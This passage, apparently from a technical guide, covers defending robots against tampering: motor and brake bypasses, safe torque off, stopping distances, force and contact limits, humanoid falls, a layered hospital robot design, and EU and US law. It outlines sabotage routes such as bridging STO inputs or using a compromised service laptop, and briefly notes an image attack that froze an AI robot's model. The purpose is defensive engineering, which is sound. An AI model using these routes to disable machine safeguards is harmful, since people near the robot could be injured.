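Tamper protection should also allow for repairs. Parts that wear out, such as fans, belong outside the protected enclosure, so that a technician can replace them without cutting through a mesh. If opening the cabinet makes the robot unusable until the manufacturer sends someone, owners will look for ways around the protection, as operators do with gate switches. Radio monitoring is easier to restore after a repair, because a technician can close the case and record a new reference, whereas a cut mesh has to be replaced.

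Someone with a technician's password could insert a device, close the cabinet and record the altered state as the new reference. The robot should therefore accept a new reference only after a second person has inspected the open cabinet, and should stay in its safe state until someone has tested every safety function again.

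## Cutting power, brakes and mechanical limits

A tamper alarm usually triggers the same response as a light curtain. The drive stops producing torque and the brakes clamp the joints. This protects people only if the motor gets no current from another source and the brakes hold. If either condition fails, the only remaining protection is the physical limits of the arm's motors, gears and links.

### Moving a motor without its controller

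Any suitable current in an electric motor's windings creates a magnetic field that turns the rotor. In an actuator bypass, someone powers a joint motor from another source or applies a voltage that releases a brake. The controller's command limits, including the speed limit of 250 millimetres per second, then have no effect because the controller no longer influences the motor.

Cryptography can't protect the signals between a controller and its motor. *Attacking Electric Motors for Fun and Profit* (Jablonski and Wijesekera, 2019) points out that neither motor current nor the pulses that control it carry any authentication. When Jablonski and Wijesekera overrode a controller's signal to a small motor, the controller seemed unable to detect it. Electromagnetic interference with motor signals exploits the same lack of authentication from a distance.

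A safety controller with its own speed sensor may still detect the movement. It would then trigger safe torque off, which disables the original drive but not a different power source, though a brake with intact wiring would still clamp.

Steering an arm this way still requires precisely timed currents. Jablonski and Wijesekera expected attacks on the cable between drive and motor to amount to short circuits and disconnected leads, which overload protection should detect. They underestimated an attacker who brings a complete second drive, although that attacker needs time at an open robot. Releasing a brake takes less skill, and a raised arm then falls under its own weight. Enclosed cables and tamper detection make both attacks harder.

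### Safe torque off

A drive feeds a motor through power transistors, which switch a high voltage on and off in a pattern that makes the magnetic field rotate. Safe torque off (STO) blocks the signals to these transistors. If one transistor fails and stays on, it can't turn the motor continuously, because continuous rotation requires the whole switching pattern.

Texas Instruments' *Implementing STO functionality with diagnostic and monitoring for industrial motor drives* (2019) describes a typical design. The drive has two STO inputs, and the motor can run only while both receive 24 volts. One channel cuts power to the input side of the circuits that switch the transistors, and the other cuts power to the output side, so either channel alone can stop the torque. The channels responded in 2.8 and 7.6 milliseconds. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels less than a centimetre in either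 time.

A faulty channel can go unnoticed as long as the other one works, so the drive has to test both.

| Fault in one channel | Effect | How the drive detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal stuck at "run" | The channel can't stop the motor | The safety controller's regular test pulses no longer arrive |
| Power switch stuck on | The channel can't stop the motor | The drive's processor sends a test pulse, and the switch doesn't respond |
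| Signal or switch stuck at "stop" | The motor stops | The fault is obvious |

A related design from Texas Instruments (2017) uses 1-millisecond test pulses. Drives can also compare the two channels, and the drive in ABB's *Safe torque off function* shuts down if they don't match.

If someone connects both inputs permanently to 24 volts, the channels still match, as with a bridged gate switch. The test pulses would then be missing, but the drive would detect this only if it checks for them. ABB describes STO as "ineffective against deliberate sabotage or misuse" in a drive manual available on ManualsLib.

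STO also leaves several hazards. The motor coasts, and gravity can keep the arm moving or speed it up. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions* page, the function is meant to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor. Springs, compressed air and the drive's capacitors still store energy, and parts of the drive remain at a dangerous voltage, so an electrician has to disconnect the mains before working on it.

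If several transistors fail together, a permanent-magnet motor can still jerk by up to 180/*p* degrees, where *p* is the number of magnetic pole pairs. With four pairs, that is 45 degrees at the motor. A 100:1 gearbox reduces this to 0.45 degrees at the joint, which moves the end of a one-metre arm by about 8 millimetres. A joint without a gearbox could turn the full 45 degrees.

### Brakes and stop categories

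In a spring-applied brake, a spring presses a friction disc against a plate, and an electromagnet holds the spring back while the robot runs. If the power fails or someone cuts the wire, the spring clamps the joint. However, an added voltage can keep the brake released. Many robots also have a manual brake release for freeing a trapped person, and a saboteur can use it too.

The brake takes time to close, and the arm can fall in the meantime. A freely falling weight drops 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, although gear friction usually slows an arm. The robot can test for a worn or altered brake by closing it, applying a known motor torque and checking that the joint stays still.

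The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways of stopping, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and safety, summarises.

| Stop category | What happens | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motor loses power immediately | Friction and brakes |
| 1 | The drive slows the arm, then the motor loses power | The drive, until the arm has stopped |
| 2 | The drive slows the arm and the power stays on | The drive, for as long as the arm stands still |

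Emergency stops must generally be category 0 or 1. The standard allows an exception where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and the machine monitors that it is standing still.

A category 1 stop is gentler on the gears and often shorter, because the motor helps to brake. But a drive with rewritten firmware might ignore the braking command or speed up. The safety controller should therefore trigger STO after a fixed time, whatever the drive reports. If that time is half a second, an arm that keeps moving at 1 metre per second covers half a metre before STO triggers. It is better to monitor the speed independently and trigger STO as soon as the arm fails to slow down.

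### Stopping distance

An arm travels at full speed during the reaction time *t*, then brakes with deceleration *a*:

s = vt + v²/(2a).

An arm moving at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², travels 0.1 metres before braking starts and another 0.1 metres while braking, for a total of 0.2 metres.

| Case | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
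| 1 m/s, as above | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| Twice the speed | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.6 m |
| Brakes half as strong | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.3 m |
| Reaction delayed to 0.5 s | 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 0.6 m |

Tampering can produce any of the last three cases, so the owner needs to measure the real stopping distance regularly.

### Limits built into the machine

A weak motor can't push hard, whatever the software commands. For a single joint, the force at the end of the arm is roughly

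F = motor torque × gear ratio × efficiency / arm length.

A motor with a torque of 0.4 newton-metres, driving an arm 0.8 metres long through gears with a ratio of 100 and an efficiency of 0.8, produces a force of 0.4 × 100 × 0.8 / 0.8 = 40 newtons at the tip of the arm, about the weight of 4 kilograms.

This is the force at the tip, but ten centimetres from the joint the same torque produces 320 newtons, enough to make a gap between two links dangerous. When the arm presses down, its weight can add to the force. The formula must also use the highest torque the motor can produce from any power source. Many motors can briefly produce several times their rated torque, and a current limit in the drive gives no protection if someone bypasses the drive.

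A slip clutch gives a firmer limit, because its two halves slide past each other above a set torque, however much current the motor receives. Similarly, the social robot described in *Quori* (2021) has a friction wheel that slips if an arm motor produces too much torque or someone pushes the arm back. The arm motors produce only about 0.15 newton-metres, and the arm's low weight reduces the force of a collision.

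Lower gearing reduces the force too, but it raises the top speed. Halving the gear ratio cuts a force of 40 newtons to 20 and lets the same motor turn the joint twice as fast, so the links can carry four times as much energy into a collision. A low-geared joint therefore needs a separate speed limit.

Hard stops are solid blocks that limit how far a joint can move. They can keep the arm out of part of a room even if every position sensor is wrong, as long as they are strong enough to stop the arm at full speed.

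Springs and counterweights can carry the arm's weight, which allows smaller motors. *Design Considerations and Robustness to Parameter Uncertainty in Wire-Wrapped Cam Mechanisms* (2023) recommends this partly because a weaker motor is safer if the control system fails completely. Suppose the arm in the example weighs 5 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.4 metres from the shoulder. Holding it level takes about 20 of the joint's 32 newton-metres. If a spring carried that weight, a motor less than half as strong could lift the same load. A balanced arm also doesn't fall when someone releases its brake. But counterweights add mass, springs store energy, and picking up or dropping a heavy part upsets the balance.

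### Why an impact needs its own limit

The 40-newton bound applies to an arm that presses slowly. A moving arm also has kinetic energy, ½*mv*², which has to go somewhere when it hits a person. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, moving at 1 metre per second, carries 2 joules. (The effective mass is the part of the arm's inertia that a person feels at the point of contact.)

Suppose the arm hits a hand that is trapped against a table. If the tissue behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, the force peaks when the tissue has absorbed all the energy:

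½mv² = F²/(2k), so F = v√(km).

For a hand with a typical stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the peak force is about 550 newtons, almost 14 times the static bound. The motor's strength doesn't appear in the formula, so a weaker motor would not reduce this peak unless it also made the arm lighter or slower.

Stopping after contact doesn't help much either. In this example the force peaks after about 11 milliseconds, and cutting the motor's torque doesn't remove the arm's momentum. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that robots react too slowly to significantly reduce the first force spike, so contact detection mainly limits the pressing that follows.

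### Contact limits in the standards

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, sets limits on force and pressure for each region of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the research behind them. One main source was a University of Mainz study that measured how much slowly applied pressure caused pain at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force. All these limits are based on pain, so they leave some margin before injury.

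The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for complete robot applications, adopted the limits unchanged as Annex M. It also dropped the idea of a collaborative robot. Under the new edition, only an application, which includes the tool, workpiece and surroundings, can be collaborative.

If a hand can move away, it absorbs less energy. Zanella and colleagues derive the highest speed that keeps the force below a limit *F*:

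v = (F/√k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H),

where m_R is the robot's effective mass and m_H that of the body part. For a trapped hand, the second fraction becomes zero. The table uses a hand of 0.6 kilograms and a limit of 280 newtons, twice a sustained limit of 140.

| Robot's effective mass | Hand | Peak force at 1 m/s | Speed that gives 280 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | Free | 200 N | 1.4 m/s |
| 4 kg | Trapped | 550 N | 0.5 m/s |
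| 200 kg | Free | 210 N | 1.3 m/s |
| 200 kg | Trapped | 3,900 N | 0.07 m/s |

The robot's mass is decisive when a person's hand is trapped, though it hardly matters when the hand can recoil. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 doesn't explicitly include the trapped case in its speed formula. They recommend using the stricter formula wherever a robot could pin someone. This seems right for a robot that may have been tampered with, because its path is unpredictable.

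The table also suggests that 250 millimetres per second may not always be a safe speed. At that speed, the 200-kilogram case produces about 970 newtons on a trapped hand. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* likewise reports that heavy robots exceed the contact limits at this speed, although the final draft of ISO 10218-2 treated contact below it as safe for blunt robots.

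### Can an attacker hack a mechanical limit?

No false reading or altered program can make a motor stronger than its construction allows. But many limits that look mechanical are settings, which an attacker may be able to change. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) lists two of the four safety presets on the UR10e, an arm sold for work beside people.

| Limit | Stricter preset | Least strict preset |
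|---|---|---|
| Tool speed | 0.75 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Tool force | 120 N | 250 N |
| Stopping time | 0.3 s | 1 s |
| Stopping distance | 0.3 m | 2 m |

Changing from one preset to the other permits almost seven times the speed and, for the same moving mass, 44 times the kinetic energy, without changing how the robot looks.

Someone with tools can also fit a stronger motor, tighten a clutch or unbolt a hard stop. This takes longer than changing a setting and leaves physical evidence, which an inspector can find by measuring the force at the tip with a simple gauge.

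A sharp tool can make an otherwise harmless force dangerous. Forty newtons spread over a square centimetre is a firm push, but on a screwdriver tip of one square millimetre the same force produces a hundred times the pressure. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) note that the standards' thresholds cover contact areas of at least about one square centimetre. In 468 tests, they dropped edged and pointed weights onto pig claws and chicken drumsticks as substitutes for human hands.

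The researchers concluded that impacts below 0.5 metres per second can avoid open wounds, and sometimes faster ones can too if the effective mass is low enough. But their results varied widely, and they repeated each condition only three times. The pointed weight cut pig skin at about 500 newtons on average and chicken skin at 78. They also tested a real robot carrying a screwdriver at 0.1 metres per second and a circuit board at 0.2. In 29 successful contacts with pig claws, neither object caused more than an imprint. These results support using low speeds near sharp tools but don't establish a safe limit for people.

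A heavy payload raises the effective mass. Adding 5 kilograms to the 4-kilogram example increases the peak force on a trapped hand from 550 to about 820 newtons, with the same motor and speed.

The biggest drawback is that limiting an arm's force also limits how much it can lift. Holding a 50-kilogram part takes 490 newtons, so an arm that can do this without a counterweight can press on a person with at least that force, well above 140 newtons. According to *Key Features of the Coupled Hand-operated Balanced Manipulator (HOBM) and Lightweight Robot* (2019), such an arm must weigh at least 350 kilograms. In the paper's alternative, a balanced lifting device carries the part while a light robot guides it. The motors can then be weak, but a moving 50-kilogram part can still hit a person hard.

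Built-in limits therefore suit small robots best, and the 2025 robot standard makes some allowance for this. IBF Solutions reports that control functions on robots in the standard's less hazardous class usually need only performance level (PL) b. Large arms still need fences, sensors and safe torque off (STO).

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If an 80-kilogram humanoid loses power and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 630 joules, roughly 300 times the energy of the arm in the impact example. Triggering STO alone could therefore make the robot fall and injure someone nearby.

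Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. At Siemens, they surrounded a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid with a conventional safety system, including a light curtain and a safety controller that sends stop messages by radio. They could use established methods to assess everything up to the stop message. In a comparable system for ordinary machines, two relays then cut the power, with a rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. On the humanoid, balancing software replaces those relays, and nobody has established its failure rate.

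The G1 took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, but it rises to almost 1.3 if the radio link takes as long as its watchdog allows. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2 metres, more than the 1.5-metre width of the robot's work area. The robot stayed standing in all 12 tests in which the researchers interrupted communication, an encouraging result, but 12 tests are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

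Whether a humanoid can stop safely also depends on what it is doing. In mid-step, it has to put its foot down first. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to estimate whether a stop would still succeed, so that the robot can stop before it is too late. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) combines two such estimates. If either is unfavourable, the robot stops balancing and lets its joints resist the fall like dampers.

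In simulation, Long and colleagues' robot stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and declined at higher speeds. The estimates wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that would fail. The failure rate may be lower in factories, because many of these movements were more demanding than factory work, but a stop that fails about once in 28 attempts can't replace a power relay.

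A humanoid is harder to stop safely if it has been tampered with. Long and colleagues' stop controller and both of its estimators depend on measurements of the robot's tilt and rotation, so one falsified motion sensor could cause errors in all three. The attacker may also control the balancing software, since the UniBLEed attack took over the movement computer of the same G1 EDU model. In that case, leaving the power on lets the attacker keep moving the robot, which may be more dangerous than letting it fall.

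A reasonable design would first command a controlled stop, then cut the power through separate hardware if the robot keeps moving. People would have to stay out of reach of a falling robot. The robot's structure can also help. According to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, the German company Neura designed its 80-kilogram humanoid to collapse onto itself if it can't recover its balance. This claim comes from the company rather than from a test.

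### Surgical robots

A surgical robot's brakes can hold its arms still, but the patient keeps breathing and may bleed. An instrument that loses power might release a blood vessel or stay clamped on tissue that the surgeon needs to free. *Physical AI* distinguishes removing the immediate hazard from restoring the conditions needed to finish the task, and locking the arms does only the first.

The designer therefore has to choose a safe state for each instrument. An arm might lock while its gripper mechanically holds its last position, and staff need a way to open the gripper and withdraw it by hand. Cutting power faster doesn't remove the need for these measures, even though experiments on RAVEN II showed how quickly a false command can cause harm.

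### A standard for self-balancing robots

BSI, the British standards body, says existing standards leave a gap. The standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the industrial robot standard doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the service robot standard doesn't cover industry. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for robots that need active control to stay balanced, including those on wheels. ISO had a committee draft under review in June 2026, and Mint reports that publication is expected by mid-2028.

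The draft covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes homes, hazards from strong magnetic fields and robots steered entirely by remote control. A second part will cover complete applications, so for some years manufacturers will have to justify their own choice of safe state.

China has moved faster, with six national standards for humanoids that take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). At that speed, a collision has a sixteenth of the energy it would have at 2 metres per second, and a controlled stop is easier. The limit does almost nothing to soften a fall, because most of a fall's energy comes from the robot's height and weight.

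## Combining the protections: a worked design and the legal requirements

Signed firmware, tamper alarms and weak motors each block some attacks but not others, so designers combine several protections. This works only if no single action defeats them all. The hypothetical delivery robot below shows how to check for that. From January 2027, EU law will also require robot makers to consider deliberate attacks, although it leaves many of the physical ones to their judgement.

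### A delivery robot in a hospital corridor

The robot is a wheeled base with one arm. It carries medicines and linen between wards, weighs 150 kilograms when loaded, and drives at up to 0.5 metres per second. Patients and visitors can walk up to it. While the robot drives, its arm stays folded in a bay behind a door. This is the weak arm described earlier, which presses with at most 40 newtons at its tip.

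A safety laser scanner monitors the floor ahead, and a foam bumper 10 centimetres deep surrounds the base. A safety controller, separate from the motion controller, can trigger safe torque off (STO) in every drive. In the safe state, the robot stands still with its brakes on and motors off, unless the table states otherwise.

| Attack route | First protection | Second protection | What reveals a failure | Safe state | Remaining risk |
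|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | Coded switch on the bay door | Joint sensors that confirm the arm is folded | A door signal that stays the same during a delivery | Standing still | Someone who falsifies both can make the robot drive with its arm out |
| Sensors | Safety laser scanner | Bumper wired directly to STO | Corridor walls missing from the scan; a bumper test at the charging dock | Standing still | A bump at up to 0.5 m/s |
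| Interference | Shielded cables and optical fibre | Arm motors too weak to press hard | Motor and joint sensors that disagree | Standing still | Repeated stops |
| Firmware | Signed firmware | Separate safety controller | Attestation at the charging dock | Drives stay disabled | One service laptop can change the settings of both controllers |
| Electronics | Locked case with tamper detection | Authenticated messages to the drives | Tamper alarm; invalid messages | Standing still, keys erased | An altered sensor can sign false readings |
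| Actuators | Motor cables inside the locked case | Slip clutches in the arm | A separate speed sensor | Standing still | Someone with tools and time can remove both |

The door switch uses the high coding level from ISO 14119, so a spare part from another robot won't operate it.

A stopped robot can cause harm in a hospital if it blocks a bed on its way to surgery. Staff therefore need a handle that releases the wheel brakes while someone holds it and keeps the motors off. An attacker can use the handle too, but on a level floor this only lets them push the heavy robot by hand. On a ramp the robot could roll away, so the maker should add a damper that limits its speed.

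### The scanner and the bumper: independent layers

The chance that an attack defeats two layers, A and B, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has failed).

Suppose a laser attack hides a patient from the scanner half the time, and the bumper misses one contact in 1,000. If the laser doesn't affect the bumper, the chance of both failing is 0.5 × 0.001, or 1 in 2,000. If the same action disabled both, the chance would be 1 in 2.

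The robot first compares the scanner's data with its map of the corridor, so it can stop if the walls disappear from the scan or seem to be in the wrong place. If the attacker gets past this check, the robot touches the patient and the bumper's contacts open. The contacts interrupt both STO lines directly, so the bumper works even if someone has rewritten the safety controller's program.

The bumper protects the patient only if the robot can stop before the foam is fully compressed. The table assumes that the brakes take 0.05 seconds to engage and then slow the robot at 2 m/s². It ignores the foam's resistance.

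| Speed at contact | Stopping distance | Speed when the foam is fully compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 1 cm | Already stopped |
| 0.5 m/s | 9 cm | Already stopped |
| 0.6 m/s | 12 cm | 0.3 m/s |
| 1.0 m/s | 30 cm | 0.9 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | 64 cm | 1.5 m/s |

The speed limit matters as much as the bumper. The bumper works as a second layer of protection at 0.5 metres per second, but at 1 metre per second it hardly slows the robot before the hard base hits the patient.

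The bumper also needs regular testing, because nobody would notice it had failed until the scanner failed too. The charging dock can press it every night. A cut bumper wire stops the robot, as it does with a light curtain.

Light that defeats one of these layers does not affect the other, but both rely on the same drives and brakes, so someone who opens the case could disable both. Even when the bumper works, contact at 0.5 metres per second could knock over a frail patient.

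### Two controllers and one laptop: a shared weakness

The firmware row looks just as strong, because rewriting one controller doesn't change the other.

However, a technician visits once a year and connects the same laptop to both controllers. The laptop holds the key that signs each hospital's settings, including the speed limit. Malware on the laptop can sign a new limit of 1.5 metres per second and load it into both controllers. Every signature is valid, the two limits match, and attestation shows that both controllers are running the approved programs.

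Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of infecting any one laptop. If the two controllers share a laptop, the chance of an infection that exposes both is 1 in 100. If they have separate laptops and keys, it is 1 in 10,000, provided that the infections are independent. Two laptops on the same office network would probably be little better than one.

The attack also weakens a layer in another row. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 64 centimetres to stop after contact, so the bumper no longer protects anyone. A designer who examines the table one row at a time would miss this. A safer method is to list everything that two layers share, such as power supplies, cables, keys, suppliers and service staff, and work out what else would fail if someone controlled each item.

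The maker can fix the laptop problem in three ways:

- A write-protect switch inside the safety controller's sealed case protects its limits.
- A second person, with a separate device and key, has to approve any new limit.
- Lower gearing keeps the wheels from turning faster than about 0.6 metres per second at the battery's voltage, although altered drive firmware could push some motors beyond that.

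The gearing is the most valuable of these because it doesn't depend on a key or a person, but it also makes the robot slower. A robot with faster gears could cover an empty 100-metre service tunnel in 67 seconds at 1.5 metres per second, while this one needs more than two and a half minutes.

### How safety and security engineers differ

Safety and security engineering can undermine each other. Safety engineers usually want a system to remain as tested and to stop whenever there is doubt, while security engineers expect new attacks, so they want to change software quickly, restrict access and keep essential services running during an attack.

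Feng and colleagues argue that assessing safety and cybersecurity separately can miss risks that arise between software, sensors and actuators. *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article in The Robot Report sponsored by the security company VicOne, similarly describes cybersecurity as extending functional safety to deliberate manipulation, not replacing it. VicOne sells products for this purpose, but the argument is sound, as the laptop example shows. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity or standards.

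An attacker can trigger the automatic stop, perhaps just by shining a laser at the scanner. The Robot Report describes an attack on AI-controlled robots in which a single image froze the model, so that it no longer responded to instructions. In a hospital, a halted robot can also harm patients by delaying their medicines.

A common compromise is to slow down instead of stopping when the remaining layers are sufficient. If the hospital robot loses its scanner, it could move to the nearest alcove at 0.1 metres per second, because the bumper can stop it within a centimetre at that speed. An alcove 5 metres away would take 50 seconds to reach. The robot should move only if the bumper passed its last test, and it should stop completely if anything else fails.

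The hospital also has to decide whether to stop its other robots. VicOne recommends containing the affected part without stopping the whole fleet unnecessarily. That makes sense for a laser attack on one scanner. But if someone has altered one robot's firmware, the others probably have the same weakness, so it is safer to stop them all.

Stop buttons create a similar conflict, because a security engineer might want to restrict who can use them. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the EU Machinery Regulation, generally requires emergency stops that people can see and reach quickly. It also forbids a machine from restarting merely because someone releases the button. The usual compromise, which fits both rules, is to let anyone stop the robot but allow only authorised staff to restart it.

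Security engineers want to fix a known flaw within days, but safety engineers have to check what each change affects and repeat the relevant tests. If the safety controller contained the robot's Bluetooth software, 12 security updates a year with two weeks of testing each would require 24 weeks of testing. The better design keeps network software out of the safety controller, so that most updates don't affect the safety functions. Until an urgent update is ready, the hospital can switch off the vulnerable connection.

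A security update rarely requires a new legal assessment, because it rarely counts as a substantial modification. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, an update is not a substantial modification if it only reduces cybersecurity risk and doesn't change the product's intended purpose. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a change is substantial only if the maker didn't plan for it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain new protective measures.

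The Cyber Resilience Act also limits automatic updates. They are the default for many consumer products, but not for products in professional networks where an update could interfere with operations. The hospital robot can therefore download updates at any time and install them at the dock once a technician approves.

A case that nobody can open makes a robot hard to tamper with but also hard to repair. The Machinery Regulation requires automated machines to have a connection for diagnostic equipment and frequently changed parts to be easy and safe to replace. The maker can put the diagnostic port outside the sealed case, along with the battery and fans. The port should be read-only so that nobody can use it to change the firmware.

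### EU deadlines

IBF Solutions lists an official correction that changed the start date of the Machinery Regulation from 14 to 20 January 2027. Some older guides still give the earlier date. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 (already in force) | Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents |
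| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 11 December 2027 | The main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act take effect |
| By 2 August 2028 | New requirements for high-risk AI in machinery take effect |

The last date comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of a package to simplify digital laws. It moved the technical requirements for AI safety functions, such as a camera system that detects people, from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, but didn't postpone the Machinery Regulation itself. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need two separate assessments for the same machine. The practical value of this change will depend on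 the technical requirements, which the European Commission still has to write.

Robots already on the market can generally stay there, because the main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act apply to older products only after a substantial modification. The Act's reporting duties, however, already apply to all products it covers. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe incidents, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour report. A flaw that only a researcher has demonstrated, such as UniBLEed, would probably not trigger these duties, because there is no sign that attackers have used it.

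The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which have their own security rules. The delivery robot only carries supplies, so it would normally fall under the act, but a surgical robot would not.

### Protection against corruption

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation, "Protection against corruption", requires that connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data, and the hardware that gives access to them, against accidental and intentional changes. The machine must also be able to show which safety software it is running and must record any intervention in that software or its configuration.

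Another section requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", as appropriate to the circumstances and risks. The machine must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each is uploaded.

In Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs*, Sylvie Mbayin of the machinery supplier Danfoss Power Solutions interprets the regulation more strictly, saying that a cyberattack must never be able to disable a safety function. The regulation doesn't require this, and no design can guarantee it. But she is right that a machine's internal data cable counts as a network, so an isolated robot can still be open to attack.

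No court has interpreted these requirements yet, so the table follows their ordinary meaning.

| Attack route | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Covered, including foreseeable misuse | Not covered |
| Sensors | No specific rule for false light, sound or magnetic fields | Protects data inside the product, not the physical quantity it measures |
| Interference | External radiation must not interfere with operation; no strength given | No specific rule |
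| Firmware | Covered explicitly | Covered explicitly |
| Electronics | Covers connected devices and hardware that gives access to safety software | Requires makers to limit external interfaces and protect data and commands |
| Actuators | The robot must still be able to stop; no specific rule for an outside power source | Protects commands, but not the current in a motor cable |

The maker's risk assessment must cover the rest, including spoofed sensors, disturbed chips, altered analogue circuits and motors powered from outside. Its scope depends largely on what is "reasonably foreseeable". A magnet or a cheap laser seems foreseeable in a public corridor, because researchers have published such attacks and anyone can buy the parts. A one-kilowatt transmitter is harder to call foreseeable. The regulation doesn't define "third parties" either, so it is unclear whether the term includes a hospital's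 own technician.

The maker can often make this judgement without an outside check before the robot goes on sale, because delivery robots are not on the regulation's list of machines that need special procedures. But an independent body has to be involved if a safety function uses machine learning that continues to change its behaviour.

### Standards that join safety and security

If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed for this purpose, its product is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a consultancy's guide, names EN 50742 and IEC 62443-4-2 as the usual references for protection against corruption. But Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*, a guide from a testing company, describes EN 50742 as still in development. *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme*, an article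 on the Czech site Lupa.cz, reports that standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also running late. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces guidance with 67 practical examples, but the guidance isn't binding.

**ISO 10218:2025** now includes cybersecurity for industrial robots, but only where it affects safety. It doesn't apply directly to a hospital delivery robot, though the maker can use it as a guide.

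**IEC 62443** is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. According to IEB Media's *A secure future for robotics* (2025), part 4-1 covers how manufacturers develop components and part 4-2 covers what the components must be able to do. Part 4-2 sets security levels by the skill and resources of the attacker a component must resist, and the higher levels require hardware-based protection, such as keys stored in a separate chip. It also includes requirements for detecting physical tampering, but compliance with part 4-2 can't show that a sensor's reading is true.

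**IEC TS 63074** connects safety and security most directly, by examining how a security weakness could disable a safety function. It leaves out physical bypasses, so it doesn't help with several of the hands-on attacks in the design table.

For those attacks, the maker has to combine other sources, such as IEEE 1848 for interference and the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 for the arm. None of them covers a skilled attacker who has studied the robot. Having people try to defeat the finished robot would also help, and the maker can include the results in its risk assessment.

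### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no specific standard for robots and relies on general rules, such as those for machine guarding, and on employers' duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. The national robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts ISO 10218 and is voluntary, although customers may require it in a contract.

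Medical devices are the main exception. Since 2023, companies applying to sell a new one that can connect to the internet have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. This requirement covers a connected surgical robot but not a robot that only delivers linen in the same hospital.
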